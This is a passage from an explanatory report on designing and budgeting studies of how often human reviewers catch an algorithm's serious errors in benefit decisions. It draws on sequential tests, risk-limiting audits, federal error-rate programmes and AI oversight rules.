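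Confidence sequences let an agency stop at any time, but their intervals are wider. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 errors, an ordinary interval runs from 60% to 78%, while a simple confidence sequence that initially weights all possible true rates equally gives 54% to 83%. A margin of 10 points would take about 230 errors with this confidence sequence, compared with 81 for an ordinary interval. An agency that wants a fixed precision should therefore sample until it finds 81 errors and use an ordinary interval. Confidence sequences are more useful when the agency wants to stop as soon as the rate is clearly above or below some limit.

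### Risk-limiting audits

Election officials already use sequential tests to check vote counts. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they draw paper ballots at random until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the greatest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) reports that fifteen US states authorised or required such audits.

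Stopping early can greatly reduce the sample needed. In *RiLACS*, Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) simulated an audit of the 2019 Canadian election result in Waterloo, Ontario. Confidence sequences confirmed the winner after about 160 of 63,708 ballots.

When the result is close, stopping early can reduce the sample by much less. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) simulated audits of Israeli elections, where a few thousand votes can change which party wins a seat in parliament. For the 2020 election, its new method required checking 35% of the ballots, compared with 99% for an older method. For 2021, the new method required checking 85%, mainly because one seat depended on 367 ballots.

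Relying on a wrong forecast of the result can also increase the sample needed. BRAVO, a popular election audit method, applies Wald's test with the announced vote share as one of its hypotheses. If the announced winner really won but the announced share is wrong, BRAVO can require enormous samples. Stark's ALPHA instead updates the expected share as ballots come in, and in some examples it needed samples about 100,000 times smaller. The agency could likewise update its expected capture rate instead of committing to 80%.

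#### Sampling guided by a score

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, extended the method to company accounts. An auditor wants to know what fraction of the total money in the accounts is misstated, and an AI system predicts which transactions are wrong. The auditor samples large transactions more often and updates a confidence sequence after each one.

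An auditor can use the AI's predictions to adjust the estimate. If the predictions are known to be accurate, the auditor can also use them to choose which transactions to sample. In simulations where every prediction was within 10% of the truth, this reduced the number of transactions needed. If the predictions' accuracy is unknown, the auditor uses them only to adjust the estimate. The method then uses the results to set how much weight the predictions get, and gives them none if they are useless.

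Lin and colleagues compared these methods on real data. They estimated the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, at 95.5% confidence:

| Method | Reviews needed for the Kenyan records (median) |
|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, sampling guided by predictions | 603 |
| Lin and colleagues, random sampling | 814 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, predictions adjust the estimate | 2,016 |
| An earlier confidence sequence, random sampling | 4,021 |
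| Shekhar and colleagues, predictions guide the sampling | More than 5,000 |

Most of the improvement came from better statistics, since guided sampling reduced the number of reviews by only another quarter. Lin and colleagues also gave every record some chance of selection regardless of its prediction, much like a minimum sampling rate for low-risk decisions.

Wrong labels were common in the Kenyan records. In another dataset, the published figures imply that about 1% of labels were wrong. Guided sampling needed 281 reviews there, while an ordinary interval with a sample size fixed in advance needed 119. The agency's missed errors are about 20 times rarer than those wrong labels. A margin of 2 percentage points would also be useless to the agency, because 2% of its upheld decisions is 3,920 cases.

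#### Applying the method to a capture rate

These audits mostly estimate an average, but a capture rate is a ratio of two unknown totals. Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, handled a similar ratio in elections where the winner needs a certain share of the valid votes. Lin and colleagues give a general version. To test a possible capture rate ρ, the agency assigns every case a value:

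- 1 − ρ for a caught serious error
- −ρ for a missed one
- 0 for every other case

The sum of these values over all decisions is the number of caught errors minus ρ times the number of all serious errors. It is zero only if ρ is the true capture rate. For ρ = 0.7, the agency's total is 280 × 0.3 − 120 × 0.7 = 0. For ρ = 0.6, it is 280 × 0.4 − 120 × 0.6 = 40, so the true rate is higher. The agency can therefore test, for each possible ρ, whether the average value is zero, and keep the rates it can't rule out.

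This test, unlike Wald's test on the serious errors alone, also works when the agency samples some strata more heavily, because it can multiply each value by the sampling weight. But large weights slow the test. In the earlier design with 7,600 reviews, each low-risk decision has a weight of 59, so a missed error among them would count as −0.7 × 59, or about −41. The imaginary gambler has to keep bets small enough to survive such a result, even though it may never happen. The agency would need to simulate its own design before counting on any savings.

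Election officials can settle the result with a full hand count, but the agency has no such fallback, because having experts review all 200,000 decisions would cost $80 million. If it runs out of money before the evidence reaches the threshold, it can report only that it has not shown the capture rate to be high enough. Its risk of approving bad reviewers remains within the limit, because it approves reviewers only if the evidence reaches the threshold.

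### Practical limits

#### Results that arrive late

Experts can clear many sound decisions quickly, but an apparent error needs more fact-finding and a panel. If missed errors take longer to confirm than caught ones, the early results will overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch. The agency should therefore enter results in the order in which it drew the cases, not the order in which experts finished them.

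Some cases will still be undecided when the study reaches its stopping point. If experts find one serious error a week and the panel takes six weeks to decide each case, about six errors will be undecided. If three of them turn out to have been missed, Wald's score would fall by 1.2, from 2.94 to about 1.7. The agency should decide beforehand how such cases affect its decision, and include them in its final estimate.

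#### A review process that changes

Wald's test assumes that the capture rate stays the same. If the agency samples current work and stops in March, it learns nothing about the new software it installs in April. It can avoid this by drawing cases in random order from a completed year of decisions. The sample will then represent the whole year even if the agency stops early, although the process it used that year may no longer exist.

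#### Less precise estimates

A study that stops early has fewer errors from which to estimate the capture rate, and it tends to stop when the results are unusually extreme. If reviewers catch 80% of serious errors, about 9% of studies using Wald's test will stop after 11 caught errors in a row and show an apparent capture rate of 100%. The ordinary interval for 11 out of 11 runs from 74% to 100%, but it doesn't account for the reason for stopping. The simple confidence sequence gives 61% to 100%. An agency that needs an accurate rate, not just a pass or fail, should keep sampling.

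#### Booking experts in advance

The same study could end after 5,500 cases or continue past 27,000, but experts can't always arrive or leave at a week's notice. If the agency has already committed to paying them, stopping early saves nothing. A group-sequential plan makes scheduling easier, because the agency can book experts for one block of about 13,500 cases and make the next block conditional on the result.

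### Continuous monitoring

A one-off study ends once it shows whether the capture rate meets a standard, while continuous monitoring runs with no planned end to detect any fall in the rate. An ordinary running total works badly for monitoring because years of good results can hide a recent decline.

A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart solves this because it keeps good results from accumulating. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, the agency reverses the signs in Wald's test, adding 0.693 for each missed error and subtracting 0.288 for each caught one. It resets any negative score to zero and raises an alarm when the score reaches 2.94.

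With enough time, such a chart will raise a false alarm even if nothing has changed. The agency therefore has to choose how often it can tolerate a false alarm, instead of capping the chance of one at 5% as it would for a single study. With a threshold of 2.94, false alarms occur about once every 270 serious errors, and the chart takes about 23 serious errors on average to detect a fall in the catch rate to 60%. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

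Finding 23 natural errors would take about 11,500 reference reviews, so this kind of monitoring is practical mainly with inserted errors. If the agency inserted five a week, it would detect the fall in about five weeks and have about one false alarm a year. Confirming the errors would cost about $104,000 a year, and the insertions would raise serious errors from 0.20% to 0.33% of reviewers' work.

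Health researchers have used the same approach to watch for unusual results among doctors. *Sequential probability ratio test* describes work by Spiegelhalter and colleagues showing that such monitoring could have helped identify Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients, well before he was caught. Deaths enter official records without a special study, but the agency must create or search for every error it wants to monitor.

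## Working out the budget in staff and money

An agency that can stop the study early still has to budget for running it in full. Most of the money goes to reference reviews, so the budget depends mainly on how many reviews the design needs and how long each one takes.

### The cost model

The total cost is:

total = F + (k₁n₁ + k₂n₂ + …) + 1,200A + 1,000M

- F is the fixed cost, which the agency pays however many cases it checks.
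- nₕ is the number of reference reviews in stratum h, and kₕ is the cost of each, so far $400.
- A is the number of cases that go to the panel of three experts, at $1,200 each.
- M is the number of missed errors that the study finds. The agency has to correct these, which might take $1,000 of staff time each. Any back payments are not a cost of the study, because the agency already owed them.

Suppose writing the protocol and analysing the results cost $100,000, getting access to the data and removing earlier verdicts from the files cost $150,000, and training the experts and running a pilot cost $250,000. F is then $500,000, or $750,000 if the agency also builds a risk score for $250,000.

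In the plain random design, 40,300 reviews cost $16.1 million. The panel judges 282 apparent errors and 282 cleared cases for $680,000, and correcting 24 missed errors costs $24,000. The total is $17.3 million, and the first reviews account for 93% of it.

At 6 hours each, those reviews take about 242,000 hours. An expert who works 1,700 hours a year might have 1,500 left for cases after training and meetings, so the study needs about 160 staff-years. The agency has 20 reviewers, so checking one year of their work would take eight times as many people a full year. Each expert would finish 250 cases a year and see a serious error about once every two years, so the prevalence effect may apply to them too.

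The other designs cost less:

| Design | First reviews | Staff-years for first reviews | Cost of first reviews | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 40,300 | 161 | $16.1 million | $1.2 million | $17.3 million |
| Overturned and upheld separated | 32,900 | 132 | $13.2 million | $1.4 million | $14.6 million |
| Score captures 70% of missed errors | 18,200 | 73 | $7.3 million | $1.4 million | $8.7 million |
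| Score captures 95% of missed errors | 7,600 | 30 | $3.0 million | $1.2 million | $4.2 million |

The minimum sampling rate that protects against a bad score would raise the last design to 12,100 reviews, 48 staff-years and about $6.1 million.

Other costs are similar across designs, because the stratified designs send the panel many real errors from the overturned decisions. They would differ more if training costs depended on the number of experts, since 160 people cost more to train than 30. The risk score costs as much as 625 reviews, and the 70% score saves 14,700 reviews compared with only separating overturned from upheld decisions.

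### The cost of finding one serious error

If a share pₕ of the cases in a stratum are serious errors, experts check 1 / pₕ cases on average to find one. The cost per serious error found is therefore kₕ / pₕ. In a plain random sample this is $400 / 0.002, or $200,000. With the 70% score, the cost varies enormously between strata:

| Where the experts look | Cases checked per serious error | Cost per serious error found |
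|---|---|---|
| Overturned decisions | 14 | $5,700 |
| Riskiest 5% of upheld decisions | 117 | $47,000 |
| All decisions | 500 | $200,000 |
| All upheld decisions | 1,633 | $650,000 |
| Other 95% of upheld decisions | 5,172 | $2.1 million |

By comparison, confirming an inserted error costs $400.

These figures help explain a budget, but using them to decide how to spend it would be dangerous. An agency that looked only where errors cost least to find would check only overturned decisions. For $1.6 million it would find 280 serious errors, all of them caught by reviewers, and learn nothing about the ones reviewers missed. Each missed error costs $2.1 million to find because so many decisions could contain one.

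### When some cases cost more to check

Neyman allocation assumes that every review costs the same. If costs differ, the agency gets the most precision for its money by also dividing by the square root of the cost:

nₕ is proportional to NₕSₕ / √kₕ

The earlier adjustment for the capture rate still applies. A stratum whose cases cost four times as much to check gets half the sampling rate it would otherwise have, relative to the other strata.

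Suppose the riskiest 5% of upheld decisions are mostly disability claims that need a new medical assessment, so that each review costs $1,600 instead of $400. With the 70% score, the best allocation changes as follows:

| | Ignoring the difference in cost | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned decisions reviewed | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Riskiest 5% of upheld decisions reviewed | 4,200 | 2,600 |
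| Other upheld decisions reviewed | 12,000 | 14,700 |
| Cost of first reviews | $12.3 million | $11.0 million |

Both samples give a margin of 10 points. The second contains about 1,600 more reviews, yet it costs $1.3 million less.

Review costs should differ between strata only because the cases themselves differ. If the agency saved money by having experts reread low-risk decisions quickly, they would overlook more errors in the stratum where each error has the largest weight, and the estimated capture rate would be too high.

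### Benefit Accuracy Measurement

The closest real programme to the agency's study is Benefit Accuracy Measurement, which checks unemployment insurance in the United States. States pay these benefits under federal rules, and the programme requires each state to investigate random samples of its payments and refusals. According to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, the payment data go back to 1988, and investigations of refusals began in 2001.

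Each week, 52 agencies (the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico) draw a few cases at random. Over a year, the ten with the smallest workloads draw at least 360 payments and the other 42 draw at least 480. Every agency also draws at least 150 of each of three kinds of refusal:

- *monetary* denials, usually because the claimant had not earned enough
- *separation* denials, because of how the job ended, for example if the claimant quit
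- *nonseparation* denials, for other reasons, such as not looking for work

This comes to an average of 907 cases per agency and 47,164 nationally.

#### What an investigation involves

The investigators gather facts as well as rereading the file. For a payment, they verify the claimant's past wages, the reason for unemployment, and whether the claimant was available for work and looking for it. They also check a national directory of new hires. The Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement A* (2024) reports that for each payment they contact the claimant and, on average, 1.7 employers from the period that determines the benefit and 2.1 job-search contacts. Some cases also require a call to another former employer, a school or a union.

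Investigations of refusals are narrower. If a state refused a claim because the person was not available for work, the investigator checks only the person's availability, not whether they had earned enough to qualify.

In the year to June 2023, 19% of people who had received payments did not complete the questionnaire, according to the Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B*. Investigators found errors in 25% of those cases, compared with 14% of the others. Among people whose claims the state had refused, between 43% and 57% gave no interview, depending on the kind of refusal. The benefits agency should expect the same difficulty with the wrongful refusals it most wants to find, and budget for getting the facts from employers and doctors when claimants do not respond.

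A review also takes much longer than its hours of work because the reviewer has to wait for replies. States must finish 70% of payment cases within 60 days and 95% within 90 days. For refusals, the requirements are 60% and 85%. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) adds that states must complete 98% of a year's cases within 120 days of the end of the reporting year. If the benefits agency's cases took 60 days each, an expert who finished 250 a year would have about 40 open at once.

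#### Hours and cost

Investigating a payment takes an average of 6.6 hours. Entering the data, having a supervisor review the case and reporting the findings take another 3.6 hours, for a total of 10.2 hours. An agency that budgets only for the investigation would leave out about a third of the work. Refusals take about 6.7 hours in all.

The Department of Labor estimates that all 47,164 cases take 396,178 hours of state staff time a year. At $58.13 an hour, this costs $23.0 million, or $488 per case. The total is less than 0.1% of the $26.9 billion in benefits that the department's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* lists for 2023.

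Claimants, employers and others spend a further 222,000 hours answering questions. Including the value of their time raises the total to $32.5 million. At the same rate, the benefits agency's plain random sample would take about $8 million worth of other people's time, which would not appear in the agency's budget.

#### Why this sample size suits common errors

Investigators found errors in 16% of payment cases (3,751 of 23,311) in the year to June 2023. At that rate, a state that checks 480 payments would find about 77 errors, enough for a useful estimate of how common they are.

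If serious errors were as rare as at the benefits agency, 480 cases would contain about one on average, with a 38% chance of containing none. All 47,164 cases together would contain about 94. If the cases formed a single random sample, they would be enough to estimate a national capture rate of 70% to within about 9 points, but too few to give a useful estimate for any one state. The benefits agency's plain random sample would be nearly as large as this entire national programme.

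A specimen state report in the Department of Labor's 2025 letter shows that the margin of error can exceed the estimate when errors are less common. It estimates that 11.6% of monetary denials were wrongful, give or take 6 percentage points. For separation denials, the estimate is 0.76%, give or take 1.48 points, so the interval extends below zero. One wrongful denial in 131 cases would give that estimate.

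### Medicare's error-rate testing

Medicare's national Comprehensive Error Rate Testing programme uses a much larger sample. It checks medical records to see whether Medicare paid claims correctly. The Department of Health & Human Services' *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* covers 37,651 claims. On its page *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, estimates from these claims that 6.55% of the money paid, or $28.83 billion, was improper.

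The sample has to be large because Medicare wants separate results for different services and contractors. From 1996 to 2002, government auditors checked only about 6,000 claims a year, which gave a national rate but, CMS explains, no rates by contractor or type of service. CMS enlarged the sample when it took over the measurement in 2003. Starting with the 2025 report, it cut the sample from 50,000 claims a year to 37,500, according to the trade magazine The O&P EDGE.

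The annual report does not give the programme's cost. At the benefits agency's $400 per review, 37,500 reviews would cost $15 million, and the cut would save $5 million a year.

Its results also show how much the cost of finding an error can vary within one programme. Reviewers found errors in 584 of 1,624 claims for inpatient care in skilled nursing facilities, but in only 22 of 650 claims from kidney dialysis clinics. At $400 per review, that is about $1,100 per error for the nursing facilities and $11,800 for the dialysis clinics. For some services with high spending and uneven error rates, the programme divides claims further, using scores for the organisations that submitted them.

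### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of personal tax returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. According to *Tax Gap*, a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), the sample for tax year 2001 contained about 45,000 returns. The annual sample was between 12,500 and 14,200 from 2007 to 2014, and about 4,000 in most years from 2017 to 2021. The IRS attributes the reduction to declining resources.

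A sample large enough for a national estimate can still be too small to give precise estimates for groups within it. The sample of tax returns used to include more than 2,500 a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to low-paid workers, but now includes fewer than 500. With less than a fifth as many returns, the margin of error for this group would be more than twice as wide.

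The IRS now uses AI risk scores to learn more from the smaller sample. For tax year 2021 it selected 1,500 returns from the whole population, giving every return some chance of selection, and another 2,500 that were more likely to lead to a large tax change.

A smaller sample also makes it harder to estimate what examiners miss. Examiners found an average of $145 billion a year in underreported individual income tax for 2014 to 2016. The IRS compared their results, estimated what the best examiners would have found on every return, and raised the figure to $278 billion. This method generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income, and fewer examiners will meet that minimum in a sample of 4,000.

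#### What an audit costs

Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, calculated the cost of in-person audits from staff time logs and internal accounts. An audit of someone in the bottom half of incomes took 28 hours and cost $5,218. For the top 0.1%, it took 65 hours and cost $15,170. These figures are not specific to random audits, but if random audits also cost $5,218 each, 4,000 would cost about $21 million and 45,000 about $235 million.

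Auditors' wages for the hours they spent directly on audits made up only 20% of the cost. The rest included management, employee benefits, time spent on other work, buildings and technology. The benefits agency should therefore check what its $400 includes:

| Basis for the cost | Hours per case | Cost per case | 40,300 cases | 7,600 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's assumption | 6 | $400 | $16 million | $3.0 million |
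| Unemployment insurance, refusals | 6.7 | $391 | $16 million | $3.0 million |
| Unemployment insurance, payments | 10.2 | $593 | $24 million | $4.5 million |
| Tax audits, bottom half of incomes | 28 | $5,218 | $210 million | $40 million |

The assumed cost of $400 is close to the cost of investigating a refused unemployment claim. But the unemployment figures are based on staff salaries, while the tax figures include overheads. If the agency's experts cost as much per hour as the tax auditors with overheads included, a 6-hour review would cost about $1,100 and the plain random sample $45 million. An existing agency would probably pay less, because it already has buildings and managers. Boning and colleagues estimate that about 27% of the IRS's audit costs would stay fixed even in a major expansion.

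#### Costs to other people and interruptions

Random audits are also a burden on people who have done nothing wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) recommends paying people whose random audits find no change in the tax they owe. In 1995, a congressional committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 towards the expenses of people selected for an earlier version of the programme. Congress did not adopt it, and the IRS came under pressure to stop the audits instead. A reference review is much less demanding, but paying each claimant $50 for an interview would add $2 million to the cost of the benefits agency's plain random design.

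A study that borrows experts from their ordinary work can also lose them. The IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years (*IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts*, The Fiscal Times, 2026). The division whose examiners carry out the random audits paused new examinations from March to September 2025. Reviewing the cases in each stratum in random order limits the damage from such a pause, as it does when a study stops early.

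### Turning an audit of final decisions into a capture rate

These programmes all measure the errors left in final decisions, not how often reviewers catch an algorithm's errors. CMS's manual (2026) describes the Medicare test as whether claims "were paid or denied properly", regardless of who or what decided them.

Reviewers with very different capture rates can leave the same number of errors. At the benefits agency, reviewers catch 280 of 400 serious errors, or 70%, and 120 remain. If a better algorithm made only 130 serious errors and reviewers caught 10, 120 would still remain, but the capture rate would be 8%. Auditors who checked only the final decisions could not distinguish the two cases.

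To calculate a capture rate from such an audit, an agency needs to:

1. Save the algorithm's original output before anyone can change it.
2. Record whether a person reviewed it, what that person decided and when.
3. Sample from a list of all the algorithm's decisions, marked as overturned or upheld.
4. Have experts judge the original output as well as the final decision. Otherwise, an error that a reviewer introduced would look like one the reviewer had missed.

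Benefit Accuracy Measurement has some of these records. Its database holds about 110 items for each case, and investigators enter 15 of them twice, once as they stood before the investigation and once as corrected. Any reviewer would have finished before the investigation began, so even the earlier values include the reviewer's changes. If software wrongly proposed a refusal and a clerk changed it to a payment, the case would enter the sample as an ordinary correct payment.

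The programme comes closer for refusals. It calculates a second error rate that excludes wrongful refusals that the state had corrected, or that claimants had won on appeal, before the investigation ended. In the specimen report, this lowers the rate for monetary denials from 11.55% to 10.55%, so corrections and appeals had caught about 9% of the wrongful refusals. That figure measures the share of errors caught after a refusal, not the share caught by the person who checked the decision before it went out. It is also very imprecise, because it represents about 1 of the 15 wrongful refusals among 128 cases.

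Medicare's report lists the kind of review each item had already received, but few items had received a kind that might involve a person. Of 24,974 items billed under Part B, which includes doctors' services, 18,900 had received no review and 6,044 had received an automated one. The other 30 had received a "routine" or "complex" review, and 6 of those items contained errors.

Keeping the extra records costs little compared with searching for missed errors. If the benefits agency already audited 30,100 upheld decisions a year, it would need only about 2,700 more first reviews, all of overturned decisions, to estimate its capture rate to within 10 percentage points. At $400 each, these reviews would cost about $1.1 million.

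## Why institutions run studies that are too small, and what a limited budget can show

Money is not the only reason institutions run studies that are too small. A plain random sample would cost the agency $17.3 million in all, but US states spend $23 million a year checking samples of unemployment claims because a federal programme requires it. A cheaper test, inserting 81 known errors, costs about $32,400 plus the work of preparing them. If money were the only obstacle, such tests would be common, but the best-documented examples come from airports and hospitals, not from offices that decide on benefits, loans or jobs.

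### Explanations other than cost

Institutions seldom publish their reasons for not running a study. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from regulators' rules and from lobby groups, whose objections to those rules are bargaining positions.

The clearest official statement that cost keeps studies small comes from the IRS, which attributes its shrinking random audits to declining resources. Businesses also complain about the cost of rules on automated decisions, but figures are scarce. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost companies.

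A shortage of experts can stop a study even when there is money for it. Colorado's law gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions if the review is "commercially reasonable". In draft rules from August, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) listed the availability of qualified reviewers as a factor separate from the cost of the review. The lenders' association AFSA (2026) objected that companies might have two months or less to prepare, which it said was too little time to set up reviews with qualified, trained staff. At the benefits agency, 1,250 reference reviews would take 7,500 hours, enough time for ordinary reviewers to handle 45,000 claims. A manager with a backlog may refuse to release staff for the study even if the budget covers it.

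The agency also pays for the study, while claimants gain most from it. This may explain why the unemployment programme began investigating refusals 13 years after it began collecting data on payments. The programme loses money when it overpays, but claimants bear the loss when it wrongly refuses them. The delay may have had other causes, such as the difficulty of interviewing people who never received a payment.

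Finding errors also creates obligations. Correcting the 24 missed errors in the plain random sample would cost little, but the agency would then know that about 96 more people had suffered serious errors, without knowing who they were. Checking the remaining upheld decisions to find them would cost about $63 million.

Fear of liability is a plausible explanation but harder to document. Crenshaw asked Colorado to clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. A company that measured a poor capture rate and did nothing would fit that description better than one that never measured it. That gives companies a reason not to measure, but it does not show that any company has decided against a study because of it.

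The best-supported explanation is the absence of a requirement to measure error rates. The large programmes for unemployment insurance, Medicare and taxes exist because governments decided they needed error rates. But all three also protect public money, so the effect of a requirement can't be fully separated from that of financial self-interest. The investigations of refused unemployment claims are the most useful example, because a requirement led states to look for errors that mainly harm claimants.

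### What current rules require

| Rule | Applies from | Measured capture rate? | Evidence of a review procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No | In part: systems must allow effective oversight |
| Accuracy indicators in the EU's Digital Services Act | Already in force | No | No |
| Colorado's rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | No | Yes |

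#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to let their overseers understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

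For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. If an organisation recorded the two verdicts separately, it could learn how often one person catches a false match that the other accepts, but it would learn nothing about false matches that both accept.

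An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the Portuguese law firm VdA, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the first date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Practical guidance has also been slow to arrive. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidance in May covered only which systems count as high-risk and left compliance for later.

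Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that software suppliers will treat their duty concerning automation bias as a duty only to warn reviewers about it. A supplier could then comply even if the warning did not change reviewers' behaviour. They also point out that the supplier has this duty although the organisation using the software controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect the bias. Neither the supplier nor the organisation is clearly responsible for measuring the resulting bias. Proving that bias occurred is also difficult, because the correct outcome of many decisions is unknown and a reference review would have to establish it.

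An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, recommended mandatory randomised trials to test whether human oversight works for each high-risk use. Article 14 does not require such trials. The EDPS defines effective oversight by its results, including whether it prevents or reduces harm, but says its paper offers no legal interpretation.

#### The Digital Services Act

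The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. These indicators describe only the software, so a platform could publish a low error rate for its filter without knowing how many of the filter's mistakes its moderators catch.

#### Colorado

Colorado's attorney general adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, reports that the rules are not yet final. A court has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

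Staney quotes a rule that presumes an AI system's output materially influenced a decision if the system scored, ranked or classified a person and someone at the organisation saw the output before or while deciding. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. It also helps to show that the employer has made a decision inconsistent with an AI output. Such a decision shows that staff can disagree with the software, but not that they do so when it is wrong.

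Under Colorado's law, people who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for a further human review. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, the reviewer must be trained, be able to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The August draft would have required organisations to record the reviewer's training, the times of the review, the evidence available, the decision and the reasons for it. The securities industry association SIFMA (2026) asked that existing business records be enough. Neither the records required by the draft nor existing business records would show how many errors reviewers had missed.

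These further reviews could still help with a capture-rate study. The adopted rules bar AI assistance in them, and the draft called for a reviewer who had not made the original decision where feasible, so some will resemble reference reviews. The agency could put the reviewed cases in their own stratum, as it would with appeals, but it should not assume every verdict is correct. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, but does not have to examine the underlying evidence, so the review would miss an error in the score itself.

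California's rules also focus on procedure. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that human involvement under these rules means that a person can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

American states have been moving from mandatory bias audits towards disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026). Colorado's new law replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* notes that the new law dropped the earlier one's compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

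The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes a separate law that does require chatbot operators to report any metrics the attorney general considers necessary to judge whether their safeguards work. A similar clause about human reviewers would give organisations a reason to measure the capture rate.

Even without a new law, auditors could ask what share of serious errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that audits of AI fraud-detection tools in US government programmes should examine how staff use the tools' output as well as the model's accuracy.

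### What three budgets can show

Suppose the agency can afford 125, 1,250 or 12,500 reference reviews, which cost $50,000, $500,000 or $5 million. Planning, preparing test cases and having a panel check apparent errors would cost extra.

#### 125 reviews

A random sample of 125 decisions has a 78% chance of containing no serious errors. If the agency instead checked 125 upheld decisions and found no errors, up to about 4,600 missed errors could remain.

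The agency should use all 125 reviews to confirm inserted errors. It can also insert sound cases for comparison without paying experts to check them, because nearly all upheld decisions are sound. If reviewers catch 88 of the 125 inserted errors, the agency could publish this:

"Our reviewers overturned 88 of 125 serious errors that we placed in their ordinary work, or 70% (95% confidence interval 62% to 78%). We do not know whether they catch the same share of the algorithm's own errors."

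The second sentence is essential because the interval accounts only for random variation. If the mix of errors had been wrong, the same reviewers could have scored anywhere from 48% to 85%.

A test this small is better at showing that review is bad than that it is good. If reviewers caught only 40 of the 125 inserted errors, the interval would run from 24% to 41%. Unless those errors were unusually hard to catch, the agency would have learned for $50,000 that it had a serious problem.

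#### 1,250 reviews

Searching for missed errors is still impractical with 1,250 reviews, because a random sample would contain only two or three serious errors. But the agency can now find out what kinds of error its algorithm makes and adjust the inserted-error results accordingly.

It could use 350 reviews to confirm inserted errors, 150 of them visible in the file and 200 caused by missing documents. The other 900 would go to a random sample of overturned decisions. Suppose reviewers catch 128 of the 150 visible errors (85%) and 50 of the 200 others (25%). Among the 900 overturned decisions, experts find 63 serious errors, of which 57 were visible and 6 came from missing documents. The estimated number of serious errors behind those 63 is:

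57 / 0.853 + 6 / 0.25 = 91

The capture rate is then 63 / 91, or 69%, with an interval of about 57% to 79%. Most of the uncertainty comes from having found only six caught errors of the harder kind. The agency could publish this:

"If our reviewers catch real errors as often as inserted errors of the same kind, they overturned about 69% of the algorithm's serious errors last year (57% to 79%)."

The estimate would still be too high if the algorithm made a kind of error that reviewers never catch.

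#### 12,500 reviews

With $5 million, the agency can search for natural errors in every stratum. It could review about 1,400 overturned decisions, 2,900 of the riskiest 5% of upheld decisions and 8,200 of the rest. This allocation suits a risk score that puts 70% of missed errors in the riskiest group, but it is fairly safe if the score turns out to be worse:

| Share of missed errors in the riskiest 5% | Margin of error |
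|---|---|
| 95% | 9 points |
| 70% | 12 points |
| 40% | 15 points |
| 5% (worthless score) | 18 points |

A plain random sample of 12,500 would also have a margin of 18 points, so the agency loses almost nothing by trying the score.

Suppose experts find 98 caught errors, 25 missed errors in the riskiest group and 2 among the other upheld decisions. After weighting, the estimated capture rate is 68%, and Webber's method gives an interval of about 54% to 77%. The agency could publish this:

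"Our reviewers overturned an estimated 68% of the serious errors that the algorithm made last year (54% to 77%)."

This interval is slightly wider than the one from the $500,000 study and much wider than the one from the $50,000 test. The extra $4.5 million removes the need to assume that inserted errors resemble natural ones, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise. An agency that compared only the intervals would choose the $50,000 test, which provides the least information about the algorithm's real errors.

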